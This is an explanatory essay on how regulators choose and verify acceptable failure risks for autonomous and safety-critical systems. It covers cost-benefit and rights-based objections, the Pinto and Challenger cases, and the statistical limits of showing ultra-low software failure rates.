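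In a test on 246 images, the network missed two of 64 cracked welds. These misses matter more than its other errors because an unrepaired crack can lead to a failure that costs tens of thousands of pounds. Referring only the suspicious images saves an estimated £300 on each sound weld but loses an estimated £2,100 on each cracked one. If cracks are the only fault, this method is cheapest overall when more than 87.2% of the welds are sound.

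The result shows that no single accuracy figure can make a model acceptable, because the same network is worth using on a project with few faults but not on one with many. But the comparison picks the lowest expected cost, without a factor in favour of safety. If failure costs were given three times the weight, the threshold would rise from 87% to about 95%. The estimate is also based on very few errors, so Di Francesco and colleagues give a range of probabilities for each kind of mistake. They add that conditions change after a model goes into use, so the ranking of methods may change too.

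### Certificates that can change

A one-time certificate granted before use does not suit a system whose risks depend so much on where it operates. Under the procedure in *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), an authority sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of input changes it covers, and the developer then uses statistical tests to show that the neural network complies. The paper applies this procedure to an automatic emergency brake and specifies what would trigger a new certification. According to the paper, no major framework for regulating AI by risk gives a number for "acceptable risk". The procedure requires the authority to set that number, but the authority still needs a reason for choosing it.

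Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, would go further and revise the certificate throughout a system's life. Regulators would approve a system for particular uses in particular places, and widen or narrow the list as evidence arrives. They model this on drug approval, in which a medicine goes to a few closely watched patients before it reaches everyone. The system is first tested in a laboratory or a simulation. It then works in real surroundings under tight control, while testers look for situations that make it fail. Finally, it works under supervision within the limits of its certificate. At any stage, designers may have to return to an earlier one.

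Their example is a delivery drone that must land wherever it is if it loses its radio connection, but must not land on a delivery robot moving on the ground below. In a simple grid model, the designers first assume that the drone is as likely to lose its connection as to regain it, and they calculate that it completes its delivery safely at least 93% of the time. If measurements show that the two probabilities differ, the designers recalculate. They might certify the drone only where the probability of losing its connection is at most 15%, which could include the suburbs but exclude the city until somebody installs more signal towers.

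Neither the 93% nor the 15% comes from a judgement about acceptable risk. Bakirtzis and colleagues say that formal methods do not show designers how to turn acceptable risk into a model, and the grid is far simpler than a real city. The idea still fits ALARP, because both require people to reconsider a decision when the evidence or the cost of improvement changes.

If the drone can land on the city's flat roofs, it can always reach its destination without hitting the robot, whatever the quality of the connection. But it may have to wait on a roof for a very long time until the robot moves away, and its battery may run down. The designers then have to decide how much delay to accept to remove the last of the risk.

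## The case against accepting or pricing risk on others' behalf

A regulator who sets a bound by weighing costs and benefits decides how much danger other people will live with. Those people may gain little, and usually nobody has asked them. Philosophers, lawyers and psychologists have raised several objections to this practice, some much stronger than others.

### Who carries the risk and who gains

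In *Seven Myths of Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2000) argues against what he calls the weighing principle, under which a risk is acceptable if the total benefits outweigh the total risks. In his example, all of Sweden shares the economic gains from a polluting factory, while its neighbours breathe the pollution and receive only a small part of the money. The factory's total benefits can outweigh its total risks however badly the neighbours do. The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette objects similarly to nuclear power, whose dangers fall mainly on people near the plants and waste sites.

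Hansson contrasts this with mainstream economics, in which a change counts as a clear improvement only if nobody loses by it. An economist who follows that rule will not approve of taking money from a rich person who objects, yet a risk analyst will let the rich person's profit justify a danger to someone poor. The contrast is a little too sharp, because economists who practise cost-benefit analysis use a weaker test. A project passes if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do so. Hansson's neighbours could fairly object that this test doesn't guarantee them any compensation.

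Total expected deaths do not show how risk is distributed. In an example with invented figures, the shuttle fleet could take either of two routes. The first causes 0.2 expected deaths a year, spread evenly over a city of 500,000 people, so each resident has a risk of one in 2.5 million. The second causes 0.1, all among the 2,000 people on one estate, so each of them has a risk of one in 20,000. The second route has the lower total, but it gives each person on the estate 125 times the risk that a city resident would have under the first.

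A certifier can respond by calculating the risk to the most exposed person as well as the total, and setting a limit on that person's risk. British regulators already do this, but the estate's risk would be within their limit of one in 10,000 a year for a member of the public. An individual limit therefore prevents the worst unfairness but still allows a good deal of it. The operator could reduce the rest by alternating the routes, or offer the estate something in return, such as free travel.

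Hansson also opposes applying one safety standard to every sector, so he would reject the argument for moving money from backup computers on trains to barriers at level crossings. He points out that road safety is part of town planning and workplace safety is part of labour relations, so elected politicians have more to consider than deaths prevented per pound. That is true, but it does not justify accepting the ten deaths at the crossings.

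### Consent and compensation

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) compares a person's rights to a boundary that others may not cross without permission. Nozick calls such rights "side-constraints" on what people may do in pursuit of their goals, so nobody may violate one person's rights merely because others would gain more (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*).

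Risk is a difficulty for rights-based theories. Stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so a certain harm can be a violation however small it is. Nozick found it hard to see how such a theory could set a minimum probability, so that imposing a one in a million chance of death violates someone's rights but imposing a one in a billion chance does not.

Part of Nozick's solution was compensation. A community may forbid an activity that endangers others, but it must compensate the people the ban disadvantages. If it forbids an epileptic to drive, for instance, it should help pay for taxis. According to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), Nozick wanted to use this idea to show that a dominant protection agency could stop outsiders' private enforcement of justice, which frightens and endangers everyone nearby, without violating the outsiders' rights.

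Passengers choose to board the driverless shuttles, but oncoming drivers do not choose to encounter them. If the certifier required consent from every such driver, a single refusal could keep the whole fleet off the road. The certifier might treat using the road as a form of consent, but many people have no other way to get to work.

Compensation looks more practical, but a standard payment would not win every resident's consent. The fleet is expected to have 3.65 collisions a year, one in 20 of them fatal, which gives about 0.18 expected deaths. At £2 million per death, that is £365,000 a year, or 73 pence for each of the 500,000 residents. The operator could pay it into a public fund, since sending out half a million payments would probably cost more than the payments themselves. But 73 pence reflects an average attitude to risk, and a resident terrified of driverless buses would not have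 accepted it in return for her consent. Paying after a fatal crash also cannot compensate the person who died.

Whether people consented also affects which risks a government should reduce first. *Pricing the Priceless* (Heinzerling and Ackerman, 2002) compares three activities that each carry a risk of death slightly below one in a million: a day's skiing, a day's construction work, and drinking 20 litres of water containing arsenic at the old US legal limit. Nobody has to ski, builders often need the wages, and people who drink tap water have rarely agreed to the arsenic. Heinzerling and Ackerman would therefore reduce the risk from the water first and the risk from skiing last. A cost-benefit analyst could allow for this by using a higher value for preventing involuntary deaths, much as British regulators set stricter limits for the public than for workers.

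### Lives and money on one scale

*Pricing the Priceless* makes the more radical claim that nobody can put a price on preventing a death. American agencies at the time valued each prevented death at $6.3 million, reasoning that people would pay about $6.30 to avoid a one in a million risk of dying. Heinzerling and Ackerman answer that if a life has infinite value, then so does a millionth of a life.

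If this argument were right, nobody could reasonably cross a road to buy a newspaper, because the tiny risk of death would outweigh any number of newspapers. People who cross the road accept a small risk for a small benefit without selling their lives.

Heinzerling and Ackerman have a stronger argument about whose payments the analysts measure. Poor people pay less to avoid a danger because they have less money. Suppose that residents of a rich district would pay £40 each to avoid a one in 100,000 risk of death, and residents of a poor district £10. The value of preventing a death is then £4 million in the rich district and £1 million in the poor one, so a safety barrier that costs £2 million per death prevented is worth building only in the rich district. Governments can avoid this particular injustice by using one national value, as Britain does.

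What people buy also differs from what they would vote for. Heinzerling and Ackerman cite the philosopher Mark Sagoff, whose students opposed a ski resort in a nearby wilderness but said they would ski there if somebody built it. An economist who counted ticket sales would conclude that they wanted the resort. Similarly, a passenger may choose the cheapest bus and still vote for a strict safety law, because the law binds every operator, which buying a ticket cannot do.

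Their complaint about discounting is partly right. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a death in 30 years counts for less than a quarter of a death today, and a death in a century counts for less than a hundredth. At HSE's 1.5%, the figures are 64% and 23%. But if future deaths counted in full, a government could always prevent more of them by investing its safety budget for another year, so it would never spend any of it.

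Heinzerling and Ackerman also found an inconsistency in American practice. The Office of Management and Budget told agencies to discount the benefit of preventing a death from the date the death would have occurred. But defenders of the $6.3 million figure say it measures the value of reducing risk, and a rule on a slow-acting carcinogen reduces risk as soon as it takes effect, perhaps decades before anyone would have died. Agencies could correct this inconsistency without giving up the method.

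Some of the examples are less fair. A consultancy's study for the Czech Republic concluded that smoking benefited the government, because smokers die before they collect much in pensions. Heinzerling and Ackerman consider the study's methods conventional. But the study counted only effects on the government's budget, and a full cost-benefit analysis would also have included the value of the smokers' lost years of life.

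Advocates reply that refusing to compare costs also kills people. John Graham, who oversaw federal regulations at the time, used the phrase "statistical murder" for spending on expensive measures while cheap ones went unused. He relied on a study estimating that the same money, better spent, could save 60,000 more lives a year. One of the estimates behind it put the cost of a chloroform limit for paper mills at $99 billion for each year of life saved. Heinzerling and Ackerman note that the government had never proposed that limit, or any of the other paper-mill measures they quote from the list. Such lists are therefore poor evidence of how much money existing rules waste. But the argument from level crossings still holds, because it needs only one real rule that takes money from a better use.

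### Acceptable compared with what?

The objection that a certifier will find hardest to avoid is that no single number can express the risk a society finds acceptable. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) make this case in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a report for the US nuclear regulator. They argue that people accept options, each with its own risks, costs and benefits, rather than risks alone.

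Whether a bound on failure is acceptable depends on the alternatives. The shuttle fleet's 3.65 collisions a year may be acceptable if the buses replace human drivers who would have had ten, but that figure is hard to defend if a few traffic lights would reduce it to one.

Fischhoff and colleagues identify three ways of making such decisions: trusting professional judgement, following precedent, and calculating the best option by formal analysis. British and American safety rules use all three, in the form of established good practice, comparisons with risks people already live with, and cost-benefit analysis, respectively. Fischhoff and colleagues argue that none of the three is neutral. Precedent, for example, tends to protect whatever technology came first, and formal analysis gives most weight to effects that have been quantified. They conclude that the choice of method is itself a political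 decision.

A certifier still needs a number, because an engineer cannot verify "the best of the available options". A public body can meet both demands by comparing the options first and then setting a bound for the one it chooses. The certifier would have to publish the rejected alternatives with their risks, listen to the people affected, and reopen the decision when a better option appears. Fischhoff and colleagues recommend involving the public partly because experts can miss things. Residents may know, for instance, that children take a short cut across the junction every afternoon. The objection does rule out borrowing a bound from elsewhere, such as giving driverless cars aviation's one in a billion per hour because it has worked for aircraft.

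### When a number becomes a licence

Critics also fear that a company will stop worrying about a danger once it has a figure that justifies leaving it alone. Their usual example is the Ford Pinto, a small car of the 1970s whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision. In 1972 a larger Ford ran into a stalled Pinto. The Pinto's driver died, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns. In the popular account, which the writer Gaynell Gavin repeats, the journalist Mark Dowie obtained a secret memo in which Ford had priced a death by burning in a Pinto at $200,000.

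The memo is real, but the account of it is mostly wrong. The legal blog Overlawyered's *Posts Tagged ‘Ford’* summarizes research by the law professor Gary Schwartz, who found that the memo concerned American cars in general. Ford's analysts wrote it for the federal road safety regulator to oppose a proposed rule on fuel leaks in rollover accidents, and they used the regulator's own value for a death. They estimated that an $11 change to each of 12.5 million vehicles would cost $137 million and prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burn injuries and 2,100 vehicle fires, which they valued at $49.5 million in total.

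The result depended on the dollar value assigned to a death, and the change would have been worth making at any value above about $690,000. That is a little under $3 million in 2002 dollars, less than half the figure American agencies were then using. A defender of cost-benefit analysis can therefore argue that only one number was wrong. A critic can reply that the company opposing the rule did the calculation and had every reason to accept a low value.

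Correcting the story does not clear Ford, because the California appeals court in the Grimshaw case found evidence that the company could have made the tank safer at little cost and had put off the change to save money.

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 is a better example, because the risk estimates were for the machine that failed. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ran from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers the lowest. At 1 in 100,000, he noted, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

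Richard Feynman put the chance of losing a space shuttle on any given flight at about one in 100, based partly on the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed in nearly 2,900 flights. NASA managers had put it at one in 100,000. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two. If the managers had been right, the chance of two or more losses in that many flights would have been about one in a million.

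Feynman also described how NASA greatly weakened the verification standard for the main engines while keeping its name. NASA at first required two sample engines to each run without failure for twice the certified time. The US aviation regulator counts a cracked turbine blade as a failure. When blades began to crack, NASA limited them to 1,375 seconds of full power, the shortest running time at which it had found cracks by then. It later argued that only a completely broken blade was a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed.

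These events are not straightforward evidence against stated bounds. NASA's officials had preferred "engineering judgment" to numerical probabilities for crewed flights, and the figure of 1 in 100,000 had little evidence behind it. Feynman used probabilities himself and thought test results should determine them. He found the healthiest attitude among the people who checked the shuttle's software, who treated any error found in final testing as very serious and investigated how it had arisen. A certifier who wants a bound to reflect the evidence would therefore need estimates from people whose budget does not depend on the answer, and would need to count unexpected damage as evidence against the estimate even if the machine came back safely.

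Consent to a risk means little if the stated probability of failure is wrong. Feynman complained that NASA had encouraged ordinary citizens to fly as if the shuttle were as safe as an airliner. One of those citizens, the schoolteacher Christa McAuliffe, was among the seven people who died on Challenger.

### Moral paralysis

The main reply to all these objections is that a rule against imposing any risk on others would forbid most of ordinary life. At one death per million hours of driving, someone who drives for an hour a day over 50 years has nearly a 2% chance of being in a fatal crash. Cooking in a block of flats can start a fire, and travelling by train with a cough can infect somebody frail. Staying at home can also put others at risk, for example if the person is the only nurse on call. Anyone who tried to follow the rule would find every available action forbidden, like a robot that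 freezes in a crowd because it classes every path as unsafe.

Treating the right not to be killed as absolute creates a problem. If the right forbids any action with even the smallest chance of killing, it forbids nearly everything. If it forbids only actions certain to kill, it forbids almost nothing, because outcomes are hardly ever certain. A defender of rights needs a position in between.

Hansson argues that everybody has a right, which other considerations can override, not to be exposed to risk by others, and that whoever exposes someone must justify exposing that person in particular. In 2000 he wrote that, except in unusual cases, only the person's own interest could provide the justification. *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (Hansson 2003) developed this into an exchange of risks, in which the exposure is permissible if it belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that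 works to the person's advantage. For example, drivers endanger one another, but each of them gains from being able to drive.

Hansson's test avoids paralysis without requiring a vote from everyone, and it gives the certifier something definite to check. The operator would have to show what each exposed group gains, including people who never ride the shuttle. But the result depends heavily on how broadly the system is defined. If it is the whole modern economy, nearly any risk passes, because almost everyone benefits from living in one. If it is a single bus route, a child who lives beside the road and never uses the bus gains nothing. The test works best between these extremes, for instance over a city's whole transport network, but somebody has to choose the system's boundary.

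### Thresholds and how they add up

Another response is that a right forbids only risks above some threshold. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, test this idea on a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to stop him is to shoot him. Shooting him would be permissible if he meant to kill them, but an absolute rule against killing the innocent forbids it if he did not, and nobody can be sure whether he does.

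Suppose that the threshold is 95% and that a witness is 96% sure of the skier's guilt, so the witness may shoot. On another slope, a second skier threatens ten more people, and the witness is independently 96% sure that he is guilty too. The chance that at least one of the two skiers is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%, which exceeds the 5% that the threshold allows. The theory therefore appears to permit each shot but forbid taking both.

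Bounds on each step of a long-running system have the same weakness. In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply that rights belong to individual people, so neither skier has a stronger complaint because the other is also in danger. On this view, the two skiers do not form a third person whose rights the two shots together could violate.

A certifier should therefore add up the risks to each person. If 100 factories each expose a resident to an annual risk of one in a million, the resident's total is one in 10,000 a year, which is the British ceiling. A certifier who examines one factory at a time will miss this, so a limit on individual risk works only if somebody records all the risks to each group of residents.

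The reply is less satisfactory for large populations. A product that gave each of 60 million people a one in a million annual chance of death would kill about 60 of them a year. If one in a million is below the threshold, none of the 60 million has a complaint. An individual limit protects people from being singled out for high risk, but a certifier who cares about the 60 deaths must also consider the total.

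### Ignoring tiny risks

Some writers go further and claim that decision-makers may ignore a sufficiently small risk, which engineers and lawyers call *de minimis*. One proposal is to ignore risks that nobody could detect. Hansson answers with a thought experiment about three chemicals, each of which gives cancer to five of the 1,000 people exposed to it. The first causes a cancer that is otherwise almost unknown, so doctors can identify every victim. The second raises the number of leukaemia cases from 10 to 15. Hansson takes this increase to be large enough to show up in the statistics, although nobody can tell which patients owe their illness to the chemical. The third harms just as many people, but nobody can detect the increase, because it raises the number of lung cancer cases from 100 to 105 and that number varies by about nine or ten through chance.

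A fixed cut-off, such as one in a million, has a different defect. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) argue in *Against the De Minimis Principle* that, under such a rule, whether a risk can be ignored depends on how many people the decision-maker considers at once. Suppose a chemical gives each person a one in a million chance of death. In a village of 1,000 people, the chance of any death is one in 1,000, and the village council may decide to ignore it. If 10,000 such villages make the same decision, about ten people will die, and the chance that nobody does is less than one in 20,000.

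Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that judging the whole population together would not solve the problem, because the regulator would then have to consider future generations and every other chemical that people may be exposed to, which no regulator can do. Applying the rule properly would therefore add to the regulator's work, which the rule was meant to reduce.

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, finds a similar problem in how one divides up the possibilities. Under a cut-off of one in a million, a company could not ignore an accident with a probability of one in 200,000 a year. But if it treated an accident in each month as a separate possibility, each would have a probability of one in 2.4 million, and the company could ignore all 12.

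Ignoring small risks also removes the reason to take free precautions. In another example from Lundgren and Stefánsson, a committee has to choose between two playground paints that are alike except that one can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the committee ignores that risk, it has no reason to prefer the safer paint.

The de minimis principle still has defenders. Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, proposes ignoring abnormal events, meaning those that would need a special explanation if they happened, whatever their probability. Several safety devices failing at once would be abnormal, but a particular lottery ticket winning would not, even though it is very unlikely. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, answer that the playground problem returns if the cancer is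 abnormal. Smith has since suggested ways to modify the theory, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. Terje Aven and a colleague defend the principle as a useful perspective in practice, and Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) reply to them in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*

Certifiers cannot investigate every conceivable accident, so they need some way to limit their work. British practice is more defensible than a strict cut-off, because the legal duty to take reasonable precautions still covers risks that HSE regards as broadly acceptable. A council that bought the worse paint at the same price would have breached that duty.

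## Whether a very small failure probability can be shown before use

Once a regulator has chosen a failure bound, somebody has to show that the system meets it, preferably before the system can hurt anyone. The most direct way is to run the system in realistic conditions and count its failures. To show with 95% confidence that the shuttle causes at most one collision per ten million turns, the operator would need about 30 million turns without a collision. Ten test vehicles making 100 turns a day each would take 82 years. The full fleet of 1,000 would take 300 days, but the test would expose passengers and other drivers to the risk. If the true risk were exactly at the bound, the operator could expect three collisions in that time.

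### The zero-failure rule

The calculation behind the warehouse robot's 2,995 clean tasks works for any failure bound ε. The chance of *n* clean independent trials, (1 − ε)ⁿ, is roughly e^(−ε*n*), which falls to 5% when

*n* ≈ 3/ε,

and to 1% when *n* ≈ 4.6/ε. The rule also works for hours of operation if the failure rate is constant.

| Failure bound | Clean hours for 95% confidence | Clean hours for 99% confidence | Time for ten copies to reach 95% |
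|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million per hour | 3 million | 4.6 million | 34 years |
| 1 in 100 million per hour | 300 million | 460 million | 3,400 years |
| 1 in a billion per hour | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 34,000 years |

Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, warns that the rule holds only if the test inputs follow the same distribution as the inputs in later use, the testers notice every failure, and earlier trials do not affect later ones. He describes a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite positioning. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. Tests with a clear signal would not have revealed this dependence, however many were run.

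A tester who sees one failure and leaves the program unchanged can still support the same bound with about 4.7/ε trials. But nobody would knowingly leave a dangerous fault in a flight-control program, and the repair may introduce a worse one. Testing therefore has to start again from zero hours after a repair, unless the engineers can justify carrying over some of the earlier evidence.

### Miles without a death

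In 2013 about 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. By the zero-failure rule, driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, made this estimate well known. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

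Many cars that are safer than the average human driver would fail this test. The test is designed so that a car exactly as dangerous as the average human driver has a 5% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. A car that causes half as many deaths has only a 22% chance, and even one that causes a tenth as many has a 74% chance.

A lemma in the 2017 RSS paper by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concerns a car that has an accident with probability *p* in each hour, where *p* is below 0.1. If engineers test the car for 1/*p* hours, they will see no accident with probability at least e⁻², or about 13.5%. (For small *p* the probability is close to 37%.) If they see none, they cannot tell the car from one that never has accidents. The paper gives 30 billion miles for a rate of one death per billion hours, which is 1/*p* hours at 30 miles per hour. To show that rate with 95% confidence,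 the engineers would need 90 billion miles without a death.

### How long software takes to fail

A program's failure rate depends on the inputs it happens to receive. Two NASA researchers worked out what this means for testing in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993). If a program receives *K* inputs an hour and fails on each with probability *p*, the probability that it fails within *t* hours is

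P(*t*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Kt*) ≈ 1 − e^(−*Ktp*).

A flight-control program handles about ten inputs a second. To keep its failure probability to one in a billion over a ten-hour flight, it may fail on only about three inputs in a million billion. That target is ten times as strict as aviation's one in a billion per hour and corresponds to an average of ten billion hours between failures.

Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would wait, on average, to see a single failure:

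| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They thought that few projects could afford to test more than ten copies, because fault-tolerant systems are so expensive. Even the times in the table are too short for a reliable verdict. A test that ends at the first failure and wrongly rejects 5% of good systems also accepts more than half of the systems that fail ten times too often. To reduce that share to one or two per cent, testers have to wait for three failures, which takes 342 years on average with 10,000 copies.

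The exception is a system that rarely has to act and can be tested quickly. If each test takes *R* hours, and the system receives *K* inputs an hour and has probability *P*(*t*) of failing within *t* hours, the expected testing time to the first failure is about *RKt*/*P*(*t*), so fewer inputs per hour mean less testing. With tests that take a tenth of a second, the same target of one in a billion over ten hours needs 1.14 million years at ten inputs a second, but 32 years at one input an hour and 16 days at one a month. Butler and Finelli warn that these figures are optimistic, because systems that receive inputs less often usually do more work on each one, which makes each test longer, and testers must also check each answer.

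Emergency shutdown systems in nuclear reactors fit this exception, since years may pass between demands. The main shutdown software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was allowed to fail on one demand in 1,000 because the station had other protection as well. *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022) reports that statistical testing eventually showed with high confidence that the software met this bound. By the zero-failure rule, about 3,000 demands without a failure are enough for 95% confidence.

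Faster computers now make much longer simulated tests possible. But a billion simulated demands provide little evidence if the simulator does not resemble the plant or if the program that checks the results is faulty.

### Why repairing faults does not close the gap

Programmers repair faults as they find them, so a program's failure rate usually falls during testing. Engineers use reliability-growth models to predict the rate after the latest repair from this trend. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. According to the model, the testers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the flight-control target, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the six programs in the experiment, the predicted wait for the last fault that had to be removed ranged from 45,000 to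 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* why reliability improves more slowly as testing and repair continue. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so each repair removes a smaller part of the remaining risk and the next fault takes longer to find. In one military-style control system they analysed, testing time increased almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time to the next failure increased less than fourfold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

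### Why separately written programs fail together

Engineers protect aircraft against broken computers by installing three and using the majority output. The same idea applied to software is to have separate teams write three programs from one specification. If each program fails on one run in a million and the failures are independent, two programs will fail together on about three runs in a trillion. At one run a second, that is about one failure in 100 million hours. Testers could check one program against the one-in-a-million bound in 35 days, then calculate the combined failure rate.

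The argument depends on the versions failing independently. If they don't, Butler and Finelli note, the system's failure rate could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100 hours. In the best-known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran them on a million inputs. The average version failed on 0.07% of the inputs, but different versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every programmer, so if one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too.

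*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) cites an analysis of the same experiment in which a vote among three versions was five to nine times as reliable as a single version. That improvement is useful, but ultra-high reliability would require a factor of many thousands.

More experiments cannot show that independence holds at very low failure rates. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in ten million hours. Testers who ran the system for 100 years would probably see no joint failure. If they assumed independence, they would claim a failure rate about 300 times too low. The three sensing subsystems proposed for RSS cars have the same weakness.

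### What a clean record is worth

Littlewood and Strigini also ask what a reasonable person should believe after seeing a program run for *t₀* hours without failure. For someone who knew nothing about the program beforehand, they calculate that the probability of another *t* hours without failure is

*t₀* / (*t₀* + *t*).

After a system has run for a million hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another million without failure is therefore 50%, and the chance that it will run for another billion is about one in 1,000. To have a 50% chance of running for another billion hours without failure, it must first run for a billion hours without failure.

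Earlier knowledge can improve the estimate, but then nearly all the confidence in the result has to come from that knowledge. In one example, testers can run a program for only 1,000 hours but want to show an even chance that it will run for a million hours without failing. To conclude this after the test, they must have believed it almost as firmly beforehand.

A good record with earlier products is only limited evidence that the next one will meet an ultra-high reliability target. Suppose a company's development method has met such a target in all *n* of its previous projects. Again assuming no prior knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next project will succeed at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Under this estimate, after ten successes in ten projects, the next product still has an 8% chance of missing its target. Few companies know that even one of their products met such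 a target.

### Refusing the system or accepting a weaker target

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited the subject 20 years after first submitting their paper. They found the basic problem unchanged, while some requirements had become stricter. The protection system at Sizewell B had needed a failure probability of one in ten million per demand, and a proposed new British reactor needed one in a billion. They describe three honest options when nobody can show that a system meets its target: use it while admitting limited confidence in it, decline to use it, or openly set a weaker target, at least for its first years. The third option makes the decision a political one about acceptable risk, so engineers do not have to overstate their evidence.

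A weaker target is easiest to defend where the alternative is already dangerous. Their 1993 paper gives the example of robotic surgery, where a moderately reliable machine could reduce the risk because human surgeons often make mistakes. A weaker target is much harder to defend for new airliner software, because existing airliners are extremely safe.

Designers can also design the rest of a system so that its safety does not depend on software having an extremely low failure probability. British nuclear guidance in the early 1990s did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed a lower failure probability had to add separate protection.

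### Dropping the number or certifying the process

Engineers disagree about what to do when failure rates are too low to verify by testing. Some want to abandon numerical claims about software. They think that asking for an impossible demonstration wastes money and encourages companies to deceive themselves. They are often dissatisfied with current certification too, and want stricter practices that don't specify a failure rate.

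Others think the same facts justify the way aviation already works. Under DO-178B, the guidance on airborne software published in 1992, and its successor DO-178C, developers follow a demanding process of specification, review and testing, but the guidance sets no failure rate for the software. Daniels and Tudor, who defend this approach, report that no passenger aircraft has been lost because software developed under this guidance failed to implement its requirements correctly. Software has contributed to accidents in other ways. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software correctly implemented requirements that made it push the nose down after a sensor failed. Daniels and Tudor would therefore put more effort into requirements and use mathematical proof wherever feasible.

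They also argue that most programs break the assumptions behind the zero-failure rule. A program whose counter overflows after 65,535 runs can work perfectly until then and fail on the next run. A program that mishandles 29 February can pass almost four years of continuous testing and fail the day after. These examples show how easily testers can choose the wrong trials. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that the examples do not meet the conditions for using the Bernoulli model. Assessors have to test a date-dependent program on a proper sample of dates, as Littlewood and Strigini also point out.

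Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Tudor objected in a 2015 exchange that a program behaves the same way every time and so has no reliability of its own. Littlewood (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, offered to speak of the reliability of a program together with its environment, which removes that objection while still allowing a probability of failure.

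The safety record of airliners is the best argument for certifying the process. Another contributor to *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* inferred from accident statistics that the critical computers of aircraft such as the Airbus A320 had failed about once in 100 million hours. That rate is ten times the usual bound, and it took hundreds of millions of flying hours to establish. The contributor doubted that anyone could demonstrate as low a rate for a new design before certification.

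The record also does not show how much of the safety comes from the process, because new airliners resemble their predecessors and have trained pilots and several layers of backup. A driverless shuttle developed under DO-178C would operate in a different environment and have no such history.

DO-178B requires 57 checks, called objectives, for software whose failure would be "major", 65 for "hazardous" and 66 for "catastrophic". The corresponding failure bounds for the aircraft are about one in 100,000, one in ten million and one in a billion per hour. Rushby (2009) points out in *Software Verification and System Assurance* that nobody has explained why eight more objectives should make software 100 times as reliable, or why one more should do so again. The objective added for catastrophic failures concerns how thoroughly the tests exercise the program's logic, not how often the program fails.

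Tudor's company also sells Modelworks, a formal-verification tool tested in a trial that the paper reports. Three methods each found all 48 errors that researchers had planted in automotive designs. Modelworks found one more and took 60% to 80% less time. This is some evidence that proof can be quick, but the trial did not measure how often the finished software would fail.

### The probability that a program is perfect

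Rushby answers the puzzle by treating the checks in DO-178B as evidence that a program may be perfect, meaning that it never fails however long it runs. Perfection requires more than correctness, because the requirements must also be right. An assessor can assign a probability to the program being imperfect. More checking can reasonably reduce that probability, even if nobody can say how it changes a failure rate.

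The two probabilities are connected. A perfect program never fails, and in the worst case an imperfect one always does, so

P(program fails) ≤ P(program is imperfect).

Estimating the probability that a program contains any fault does not by itself help much with an ultra-high reliability target, because nobody can justify putting that probability at one in a billion for a large program. But the estimate limits the chance of failure over any length of operation. If an assessor is right to put the probability of a fault at one in 1,000, the chance that the program ever fails in the life of the fleet is at most one in 1,000.

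### Two channels, one of them possibly perfect

Sizewell B has two ways to shut down its reactor. One is the main software system, with about 100,000 lines of code, and the other is a much simpler hard-wired system. Either can make the reactor safe. Littlewood and Rushby (2009), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, use this kind of arrangement to reach lower failure probabilities than testing could show for either channel alone. Let *p_A* be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a demand, and *p_B* the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect. Then

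P(system fails on a demand) ≤ *p_A* × *p_B*.

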